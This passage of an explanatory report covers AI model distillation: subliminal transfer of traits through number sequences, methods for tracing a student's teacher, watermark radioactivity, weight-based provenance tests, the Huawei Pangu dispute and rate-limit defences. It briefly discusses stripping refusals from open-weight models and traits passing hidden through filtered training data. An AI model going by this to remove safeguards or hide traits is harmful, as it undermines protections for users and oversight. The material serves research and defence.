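4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on what remains, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite. With the student's standard instructions, Nief and colleagues' strongest result was a Qwen model whose preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

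Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student had the same base model, but not when the two started from different random weights. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Suppose its tendency to write a certain number is *a* + *b*, and its preference for cats is *b*. Raising *b* by 1 creates a teacher that has a stronger preference for cats and writes the number more often. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers has to raise *a* + *b* by 1 to match. Both weights affect the sum equally, so training raises each by 0.5, which strengthens the student's preference for cats. In a student that started from different weights, the tendency to write the number might be *a* − *b*. Training on the same numbers would then lower *b* and weaken that preference.

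Cloud and colleagues' theorem generalises this. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J record how much each output moves when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, with a step size η, its first step is

step = η JᵀJΔ

and its overlap with the teacher's change is

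Δ · step = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The argument requires the same J for both models, so they must have the same starting weights. It also applies only to a small step and doesn't establish how much of the trait passes.

In later experiments, Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) found that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary but makes a big difference. They counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, with a typical rise of 35 percentage points. When the two Pythia models had different starting weights and saw their pre-training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical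 rise of less than one point.

How the numbers carry the trait is still unclear. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the link between animals and numbers arises by chance in the model's weights. When they added the same random noise to teacher and student, the student picked up more of the teacher's preference. They also point out that shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in Cloud and colleagues' work. But when Tang and colleagues preserved only how often each number appeared, 40–92% of the effect survived in Pythia models.

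Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It vanished when they trained all the weights instead of only the small set that LoRA adds, and it mostly vanished when they changed the model's standing instructions between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but their model had only 160 million weights.

This effect should be weak when someone trains a Qwen or Kimi model on Claude's answers, because the models start from different weights. It is a bigger concern when a developer trains one version of its own model on the outputs of another, because an unwanted trait may pass to the student even if the developer removes every visible sign of it from those outputs.

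### Would inherited refusals matter?

One objection to the companies' safety argument is that people can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because it tested only what users could get through prompts, not what they could get by removing the safeguards. DeepSeek also warns that further fine-tuning can compromise a public model's protections. Whether the student learned refusals from its teacher makes little difference to an attacker skilled enough to remove them.

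But most users never alter a model's weights, and some safeguards protect the users themselves. For example, someone whose agent reads email has no reason to remove its protection against hijacking.

The objection is stronger for deliberate misuse, but it also supports part of the companies' case. If refusals in an open-weight model can't stop a determined attacker, its abilities matter most, and distillation can move abilities from a monitored service into a model that anyone can run. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within eleven days of launch. Anyone who downloaded them could try to remove the model's refusals, whether those came from Claude or from Moonshot's own training.

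## Can a model's teacher be identified from the model itself?

Comparing weights can't reveal the teacher of a student trained only on text, and outsiders rarely see the provider's account records, so they usually have to rely on the student's behaviour. Anyone who can question a released model can look for habits it might have learned from a particular teacher, but it might also have learned them from chatbot answers on the web.

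### Models that give the wrong name

Models commonly misidentify themselves, so DeepSeek's V3 calling itself ChatGPT is weaker evidence of distillation than many people took it to be. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) found the mistake in 26% of the models tested and attributed it mostly to hallucination (made-up answers) rather than copying. *Just Ask* (2026) found it in 11 of 41 models. Five of them named OpenAI as their developer, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", which is hard to explain by distillation.

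Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, measured the habit under pressure. Their software kept rewording its questions to get each model to contradict the facts about its origin, and they counted how often it claimed to be some other known model. V3 did so in 25% of attempts and R1 in 29%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never gave a suspicious answer. They also compared base models with the finished assistants built on them:

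| Model | Base version | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |

Lee and colleagues concluded that base models are more heavily distilled, but a simpler explanation is that base models learn mostly from web text and have not yet been trained to give their own names. Meta's 70B base model misidentified itself more often than V3 did. The Qwen figures show that ordinary fine-tuning can completely remove this error, so a model that names itself correctly may still have been trained on another model's outputs.

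Differences between one company's models are a little more informative. Alibaba's closed Qwen-Max often referred to Claude, while its open Qwen2.5 models mainly referred to GPT. If the models learned from similar web pages, something other than those pages must explain the difference, though the test can't show what.

### Stylistic fingerprints

Models also have recognisable styles. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models. On another 1,000 answers from each, it picked the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier trained on answers with the words in random order still scored 88.9%, so word choice provides much of the signal. For example, ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "based on". A classifier could still reach 91.4% after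 another model had paraphrased all the answers.

Student models inherit these styles. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

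If a classifier of this kind attributes a suspect model's answers to another model, that other model is not necessarily the teacher, because the classifier can only pick from the models in its training set. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training set, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. When they left out V3, it attributed 76% of V3's answers to Microsoft's Phi-4, even though ChatGPT was also an option. Phi-4 and V3 both came out in December 2024, so Phi-4 is very unlikely to have been V3's teacher. Some newer classifiers have the same limitation, including those in *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), which pick from 11 models.

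Copyleaks, which sells detection software, found that 74.2% of R1's texts matched OpenAI's style. Its system uses three classifiers trained on text from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models. It names a source only if all three agree, and it can also return "none of these". Digital Journal reports a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

That figure measures how reliably the system assigns single texts to the models that wrote them, not how often a model that wasn't distilled from OpenAI's models would resemble them anyway. The result for Phi-4 is a reason for caution. Fudzilla reports that 99.3% of Phi-4's texts matched no known model, which supposedly confirmed that it was developed independently. But Microsoft used a lot of synthetic data to train Phi-4, and Sun and colleagues' classifier attributed most of Phi-4's answers to ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

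Lee and colleagues used a graded score instead of a label. A judge model rated how similar each model's answers were to GPT-4o's, from 1 to 5. V3 scored 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63, while an earlier version of GPT-4o itself scored 4.24. To check the method, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data, and its score rose with each pass. This shows that the score responds to imitation, but not what an independent model would score, so nobody knows how high a score must be to suggest distillation.

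### Tracing a teacher through grammar

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on the outputs of five open models and tried to identify each student's teacher. Measuring the similarity of student and teacher texts was almost useless. Sentence structure worked better. The team found the most common four-word part-of-speech patterns in the teachers' outputs, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition ("a gripping story about"), and trained a simple classifier on them.

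The grammar-based classifier's accuracy ranged from 51% on one set of science questions to 71% on summaries of medical papers, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier using the words themselves scored between 44% and 68%. Grammar clearly carries some information about the teacher, but even the best result was wrong 29% of the time, and the classifier only had to choose among five candidates that were known to include the teacher.

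### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A stronger method from 2026 looks at how a model has changed. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, take text from each candidate teacher and measure how predictable it is to the suspect model and to an earlier model from the same family, the reference. The score is

score = ℓ_reference − ℓ_suspect

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, the same loss that training pushes down. Suppose teacher A's text has a loss of 1.2 under the reference and 0.9 under the suspect, and teacher B's has 0.8 and 0.75 (invented numbers). B's text is easier for both models, so a test that looked only at the suspect would pick B. But the suspect has improved by 0.3 on A's text and only 0.05 on B's, which points to A.

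Rawat and colleagues trained 19 students themselves, and the method ranked the right teacher first among four candidates every time. It also correctly picked R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models. In one test, training on 32 examples was enough for the method to identify the teacher.

Deciding whether a model had any of the candidates as a teacher is harder, because the auditor has to choose how large a lead counts as evidence. The researchers tested this with the true teacher on the list and then with it removed, so that any accusation would be false:

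| Students tested | Correct detections | False accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Own students, threshold set using the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Own students, threshold set using other teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Released students of R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Even with no false accusations in 19 trials, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 15%. The method also depends on having the teacher's reasoning. It never identified R1 as the teacher when the team used only R1's final answers. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning from customers, so outsiders can't run the test properly on the teachers at the centre of the current disputes.

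Rawat and colleagues nevertheless tried the method on R1, and o1 ranked near the top, along with an Alibaba model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They also noticed that o1 and its successor o3 often use characters outside the basic English set. For student models trained on o1's text, those characters were more predictable than plain substitutes by 0.06 to 0.07 on the team's scale. For R1, the gap was 0.94.

This is suggestive, but the gap is oddly large, at 13 times the gap in models known to have learned from o1. The reference was a much older and smaller DeepSeek model, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the two models. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model, the method used the even older GPT-2 XL as the reference and ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview highest among the candidate teachers. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also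 helped fund the research.

### A secret pattern in the teacher's text

All these methods look for habits that a teacher happens to have. A provider can also create one deliberately by watermarking its model's text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that training on such text leaves a faint trace of the watermark in the student, which they call radioactivity.

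In one common scheme, the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to choose a "green list", say a quarter of the vocabulary, and makes those tokens slightly more likely to come next. The list changes at every step, so readers notice nothing. To test a suspect model, the provider collects its text, recomputes the lists with the key and counts the green tokens. If the model never trained on watermarked text, the count G over N tokens should follow a binomial distribution with a green share of γ. A convenient summary is

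z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25 and N = 600,000, a model that was not trained on the watermarked outputs should produce about 150,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 335. A count of 151,500 is only a quarter of a percentage point above the expected share, but it gives a z of about 4.5. A count at least that high would occur by chance about four times in a million.

This works only if each token is independent evidence. Repetitions of a phrase add no new evidence, and neither do green tokens that the model copies from its prompts. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of tokens once and ignore those that were in the prompt. Without these corrections, their test on models available only through an API gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ even for models that had not been trained on watermarked text, which would falsely indicate that they almost certainly had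 been.

With the corrections, the test gave p-values below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of an open-weight student's fine-tuning data carried the watermark. For a student that could only be queried, the same result required about 10%. Further fine-tuning on human-written text raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, but the watermark was still detectable.

That test loses power when the watermark depends on more of the preceding tokens. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) at Meta developed an alternative in *Watermark Basins*. They feed the suspect's answers to a separate small model and compute how its weights would have to change to make those answers more likely. They do the same with teacher text watermarked under the real key and under each of 999 decoy keys. If the changes for the real key's text resemble the suspect's more closely than those for any decoy key's text do, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

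This method was tested on 1,200 student models trained on mathematical reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of students with the simplest watermark and 45% with the hardest, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the older test. Most of the students it missed had learned little mathematics. The watermark survived the removal of low-quality examples from the training data, later reinforcement learning, and any compression that left the student usable.

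The test failed under other conditions. It did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training data carried the watermark. It flagged few of the student models trained on mathematics when the auditor asked them about code instead. After those students were fine-tuned further on general reasoning, it flagged only 3% of them, at a threshold where it would flag 5% of models that had not trained on the teacher's outputs. A test with access to the weights and the original training text still flagged most of them.

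Rewriting a teacher's outputs before training may also hide their source. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that light editing probably leaves some of the watermark but a complete rewrite does not. Rawat and colleagues say that if one model rewrites another's answers before training, it is unknown which of the two their method would identify as the teacher.

Watermarks also can't settle the older disputes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Google watermarked its models' text, OpenAI did not, and Anthropic had no text watermark that the institute could find. Anthropic announced one in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, too late to mark the exchanges it says Chinese developers collected between May and July. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists every Claude model from Opus 4.5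 onwards as supported. But the watermark works by choosing between equally good words, and code, allegedly one of the accused developers' main targets, offers few such choices.

### How a good test can accuse the wrong model

A false-alarm rate depends on which innocent models the researchers tested. Suppose a test catches 80% of a teacher's deliberate students and flags only 2% of models that have never encountered the teacher's text. Now apply it to 1,000 released models, many of which have absorbed the teacher's answers from web pages (all numbers invented):

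| Group | Models | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately distilled from the teacher | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Absorbed the teacher's text from the web | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| Neither | 350 | 2% | 7 |

The test flags 167 models, but only 40 of them (24%) were deliberately trained on the teacher's outputs. If no other model had picked up the teacher's text by accident, the test would have wrongly flagged 19 models, and 68% of its flags would have been correct.

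By DeepSeek's own account, V3 belongs to the middle group if the teacher is an OpenAI model. A stricter threshold may not help much, because models in this group have learned from the teacher. As watermarked text spreads across the web, watermarks will run into the same problem.

If other evidence, such as account records, already suggested a 50% chance that a developer had distilled the teacher, a positive result from the same test would raise the probability to about 86%. These tests are therefore much better at checking a specific suspicion than at searching every released model for signs of distillation.

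### What each method could prove

If a model calls itself by another model's name or writes in another model's style, that may justify an investigation. Neither sign alone would meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", because too many models show these signs for innocent reasons. Grammar patterns could help identify the teacher from a few candidates once other evidence showed that it was among them.

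Rawat and colleagues' comparison might meet the civil standard of proof if the auditor had a closely related earlier model, the teacher's full reasoning and a threshold tested on that teacher. Their test of R1 lacked at least the first two. A watermark could prove almost beyond doubt that a model had trained on the teacher's text, but not that the developer had collected that text from the teacher, because Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies the customer.

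A provider would need the exchanges themselves to make that link. Sander and colleagues found that someone who has both the student's weights and the exact text it may have trained on can get p-values around 10⁻³⁰, even without a watermark, by checking whether the student assigns that text unusually high probability. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights. If Anthropic kept the exchanges it attributes to them, it could test whether those models assign higher probability to Claude's replies to the suspect accounts than to similar replies to other customers. An independent expert would also have to see the records, or outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic's account.

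## How are descendants of a model traced on open repositories?

A model built from another model's weights is much easier to trace than one trained only on another model's text. The developer often names the original model, and if not, the new weights usually still resemble the original's. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, lets uploaders record where a model came from, but its categories all describe the reuse of weights, so none fits a model that supplied only outputs for training.

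### What uploaders record

An uploader can add a model card, a text file that describes the model and begins with a block of structured entries. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, one entry gives the base model, and the site uses it to link the two models' pages. The site also works out how the two are related, unless the uploader specifies this. It recognises four relations:

- *Fine-tune*: the developer trained the parent's weights further.
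- *Adapter*: the developer trained only a small set of extra weights, as with LoRA. The upload contains nothing else, so users also need the parent.
- *Quantisation*: the developer stored the parent's weights less precisely to save memory. A weight of 0.4137 might become 0.4.
- *Merge*: the developer combined the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. The uploader can list all the parents.

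Other entries give the licence and the training datasets. Someone who fine-tunes a Qwen model on R1's answers can list Qwen as the base model, but R1 contributed no weights, so the dataset entry is the closest place to record R1's role. If the dataset is public and its page names the model that wrote it, as with OpenThoughts-3, readers can find the teacher through that page. This is rarely possible, since *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets. A private collection of Claude's answers would have no page to link to.

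Uploaders can also leave everything blank, since Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says cards are optional. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent. Some of the others are base models without parents, so this figure doesn't show how many links are missing. Links also break when someone deletes a parent model. Of the 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 had disappeared from the site, including a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that 3,038 entries still pointed to.

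### How large the families are

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the most detailed study of these records and connects 1.86 million models into family trees. One tree starts with a Granite model from IBM and has 147 members. The IBM model has 18 children, 13 quantisations and five fine-tunes. Of these, only two fine-tunes have children of their own, but the tree spans five generations.

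Most lines of descent are short. The data include 191,072 fine-tuning links. About 21% of the fine-tuned models also have a recorded grandparent, and about 6% have a great-grandparent. Some models, however, are nearly 40 generations from the start of their family. Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.4% of quantised copies had no recorded children, probably because developers prefer to build on the more accurate original.

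Laufer and colleagues also compared models' tags and other structured entries. Two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, so developers tend to change the same things. Derivatives usually list fewer languages than their parents, most often English. Their model cards are about half as long as their parents' on average, and about 30% contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". The cards therefore give less and less information about how each model was made with each generation.

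*The ATOM Report* (2026) reports that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Alibaba's Qwen models. The share built on Meta's Llama was 11%, down from 25% in November 2023. A share for DeepSeek would be hard to interpret because its best-known small models are Qwen and Llama models that it trained on text generated by R1. A count that traces weights back to their origin credits those models to Alibaba and Meta.

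These figures cover only recorded links. Laufer and colleagues also treat two sizes of the same Qwen release as separate families if the developer published each as its own base model.

### Licences that change on the way down

A parent model's licence may restrict what people can do with its descendants, but uploaders choose the licence label for each new model. Laufer and colleagues compared the labels of parent and child across 320,065 links and found that they differed in 15% of cases, or about 48,000.

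The licence changes mostly went in one direction. The researchers looked for the ordering of the 20 most common licences that best matched the changes, and 84% of the changes followed it. About half of random changes would have followed any given ordering. Google's Gemma licence and several of Meta's Llama licences came near the start, and more permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 came later. When the child of a model under the Gemma licence had a different label, that label was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Gemma licence bans certain uses and requires developers to pass its terms on to recipients, and neither Apache 2.0 nor MIT does.

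Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure on developers to be open outweighs their fear of legal action. Some uploaders may also be careless and choose a familiar licence without reading the parent's. The 15% is not a count of violations, because some licences allow developers to release derivatives under different terms.

More restrictions disappear when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project used a model, the project had a permissive licence that left out restrictions in the model's licence. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that licences written for machine learning were kept in only 4.2% of such steps. These figures may overstate the problem, because a project's licence may cover only its own code and leave the model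 under its original terms. But someone who reads only the project's licence could easily miss restrictions set earlier in the chain.

### Finding a missing parent from the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a child stays numerically close to its parent. Horwitz and colleagues measure this with

D = Σₖ (aₖ − bₖ)²

where aₖ and bₖ are the corresponding weights of two models. Suppose a parent has just two weights, 0.50 and −0.20, and its child has 0.51 and −0.22. The distance is 0.0005. An unrelated model with weights of −0.10 and 0.40 is at a distance of 0.72.

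The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which came first. Horwitz and colleagues therefore use upload dates, since the parent was older in 99.7% of documented pairs. They also assume that quantised models have no children. A quantised copy is almost as close to the original's children as the original is, so without this assumption the method often picks the copy as the parent. On one Llama family, dropping the assumption reduced accuracy from 80% to 37%.

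With all its rules, the method found the recorded parent for 79% of the models in a Qwen family, 80% in a Llama family and 85% in a Stable Diffusion family. An earlier method found between 19% and 51%. The newer method is accurate enough to fill gaps in a map of models but not to accuse a particular developer, because about one link in five is wrong. The test families included only models whose parents were already on record, and undeclared descendants may be harder to place.

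### Testing whether two models share an origin

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) address the narrower question of whether two models started from separate random weights. Their test relies on the order of units inside a network layer being arbitrary. Shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers, so the 500th unit of one model has no reason to resemble the 500th unit of another trained independently. Fine-tuning preserves the order, so the units of a parent and child do match.

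The simplest version shuffles one model's units 99 times and checks how similar each shuffled copy is to the other model. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / 100

If no shuffled copy is as similar, the p-value is 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the matches are in the same order. For related models, the p-value can be too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent.

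Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B. The faster tests identified all 69 related pairs. They linked Llama 2 to version 1.5 of Vicuna but not to version 1.1, which LMSYS had built on the original Llama. They also linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. They did not link two models that the team had trained on the same data from different random starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also found that models with different random starting weights remained distinguishable, even after training on identical data in the same order.

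These tests require both models to have the same design, and a developer who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat them by reordering the model's units. Zhu and colleagues designed another test for such cases. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test correctly matched layers of the smaller model to the layers they came from. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were close to what chance would produce. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes another method that can compare models with different tokenizers and numbers of layers.

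None of these methods can reliably tell a parent from a sibling. Zhu and colleagues also count a student as independent of its teacher when the two started from different random weights, even if the student trained on the teacher's outputs.

### Testing descent through questions

Weight tests don't work on a model that is available only through an API. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, instead send the same short random prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent, and compare only the first token of each answer. Their measure is

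μ = prompts with the same first token / all prompts

A high rate of agreement (μ) isn't enough to show that one model descends from another, because two separate pre-trained models in the study agreed on 64% of prompts. The researchers therefore also compare the suspect with control models that are not its ancestors, and they report a candidate as the parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

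As an invented example, suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. The difference is about 6.7 standard errors, far more than chance would produce. If the counts were 520 and 500, the difference would be only 0.9 standard errors, too small for a positive result.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the links they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of all real links. Using more prompts revealed more real links but also produced more false ones, because the test began to pick up small similarities between unrelated models. The results also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four chosen at random, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real in the more varied of their two collections.

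The largest models they tested had 4 billion weights, and they assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. Similar outputs can also be misleading evidence of descent. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of the original Llama, which Meta had trained separately, than to those of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2.

### From a reasoning trace to a merged model

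An example shows where each method works. DeepSeek made a student model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on R1's reasoning traces and other samples. Suppose one user uploads a copy of this student with each weight stored in four bits, and another merges the student with a coding model that also started from Qwen2.5-32B. The copy and the merge are hypothetical, but users routinely make models like them.

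| Step | Repository record | Weight tests | Query test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's text to student | No relation fits, and the samples are not public | Can't detect it | Would probably identify Qwen instead |
| Qwen2.5-32B to student | Visible if DeepSeek enters the base model | Should detect it | Would probably detect it |
| Student to four-bit copy | Visible if the uploader links the student | Should detect it | Would probably detect it |
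| Student and coding model to merge | Visible if the uploader lists both | Should detect a shared origin | Names one parent at most |

The query results are guesses, since Nikolić and colleagues tested only much smaller models.

A little arithmetic shows why merging makes descent harder to read. Call Qwen's original weights *w*, the changes from training on R1's text *a*, and the changes from training on code *b*. The average of the two models is

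½(w + a) + ½(w + b) = w + ½a + ½b

The merged model still contains all of Qwen's original weights and half of each set of changes. An independence test would therefore link it to the student, the coding model, Qwen2.5-32B itself and every other fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B. Identifying the two models the user merged requires a more specific tool. *modelDNA* (2026) describes one that reads samples of the weights and tries to distinguish copies, quantised copies, fine-tunes and merges.

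The link to R1 is the easiest to lose. The merged model may reason better because of R1's traces, but to discover this, readers have to follow the record to the student and then find out how DeepSeek trained it. If the uploader lists only Qwen2.5-32B as the parent, the record no longer leads to R1. A weight test can restore the link to the student, but linking the student to R1 requires DeepSeek's own account or behavioural evidence.

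### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE. Four days later, an anonymous author called HonestAGI wrote in an analysis posted on GitHub that Huawei had apparently derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost, the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion weights, about five times as many as the Qwen model. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), the paper making the accusation, proposes that Huawei used upcycling, which means copying parts of an ordinary model several times to build a larger one, then training it further. The author measured the spread of the attention weights (which relate tokens to each other) in each layer and compared how it changed from layer to layer in the two models. The correlation was 0.927, where 1 is a perfect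 match.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The Decoder reports that someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, but that an archived copy remains.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it reduces billions of weights to a few numbers per layer. Suppose the spread in four successive layers is 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4 in one model and 2.0, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.9 in another (invented numbers). The correlation is 0.97, only because both sets rise with depth. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) later found that this measure gives high scores even to models with independent origins, while two other weight-based measures gave them scores near zero. *modelDNA*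 also cites the Pangu dispute as a reason for researchers to publish scores for unrelated pairs alongside any such result.

The author also cited a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code. The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can do that and still train its own weights. Huawei said it had followed the relevant standards when it used other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

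The accusation therefore remains unproven, but Huawei's denial doesn't settle the matter, because Huawei had a lot to lose by admitting that the weights came from Alibaba. It had promoted Pangu Pro MoE as the first large model built entirely on its own Ascend chips. Because the weights are public, researchers can compare individual units and layers with Qwen's, which would provide much stronger evidence than the correlation. Huawei could also release copies of the model saved early in training, which would help show whether training started from random weights.

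## Can rate limits and other technical controls stop the transfer?

A test on a finished model can at best show that a transfer has already happened. The most obvious tool for preventing one is a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. Anthropic's figures show why a rate limit does little unless accounts are hard to get.

### Requests per account

By Anthropic's figures, Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, which a provider could reduce with a fairly strict limit. Moonshot allegedly relayed customers' requests through 5,380 accounts, averaging fewer than six requests per account per day. Together, those accounts still handled almost 30,000 requests a day, enough to match the size of Alpaca's training set in two days, though Moonshot may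 have gathered usable data more slowly if it saved only some of the exchanges.

The number of accounts a distiller needs is the total traffic divided by the limit:

| Daily limit per account | Accounts needed for Alibaba's peak (3 million a day) | Accounts needed for Moonshot's relay (30,000 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 300 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 3,000 |

A limit of 100 exchanges would annoy honest customers, because a coding agent that needs 50 exchanges per task would reach it after two tasks. A limit of 10 would make the service useless to most programmers, but Moonshot could still have kept collecting the model's outputs through its 5,380 accounts.

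A per-account rate limit restricts a distiller only if they can't get more accounts. The proxy network that Anthropic reported in February had more than 20,000 accounts, so it could have sent 2 million requests a day under a daily limit of 100 per account.

The price of accounts matters as well as their supply, because it is spread over the requests each account sends before the provider bans it. Suppose an account costs $1 (an invented price) and sends 1,000 requests. It then adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each answer, while a 5,000-token answer itself costs 20 cents at the prices used earlier. If the provider bans the account after eight requests, it adds about 12 cents per answer. Fast bans can therefore make a rate limit much more effective. Anthropic bans some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report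 on the company's defences.

### Identity checks and regional blocks

Identity checks are meant to make accounts harder to get. Anthropic doesn't require documents from everyone, but it may ask for them when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale or use from China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It had already tightened verification for education, security research and startup accounts, which fraudsters exploited most often.

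A regional block alone is easy to get around. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's relay network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic sells access. Identity checks are harder to pass, but neither control does much about stolen API keys, which belong to real customers who would pass both. Anthropic's September report gives no figures for how many fraudulent accounts the checks stop, so it is hard to say how much they have reduced the supply.

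A provider could check every customer before the first request, which would probably catch more fraud. It would also put off people who only want to try the service, and some who have good reasons not to hand over a passport. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

### Looking for groups of accounts

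If each account looks ordinary, the provider has to examine many accounts together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) starts from this idea because a single request is usually ambiguous. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt means nothing on its own, but it suggests distillation when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Alibaba's pipeline put the same fixed instruction into every request.

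Providers usually link accounts by their payment details, internet addresses and other technical data. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied what a provider could still detect from the questions alone if the distiller hid all of that data. The study added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to real chatbot conversations. Each account sent about five requests a day, close to the rate in Moonshot's relay. The software summarised the topics each account asked about, compared them with the previous month's traffic, and looked for groups of accounts whose topics had shifted in the same direction. After fixing the design, Khilar tested it once on 17 weeks of conversations that had not been used to build it.

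When the campaign drew its questions from one mathematics data set, the three main detectors caught it in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, methods that examined accounts one at a time had caught almost nothing. When half the questions were ordinary ones, only one detector still worked, catching the campaign in 50–96% of weeks.

The 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of those in each test, but they would be only 0.05% of 100,000 customers. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable once the campaign's share fell to 2.5% or less. When the campaign grew gradually, the software learned to treat part of it as normal, and the best detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%.

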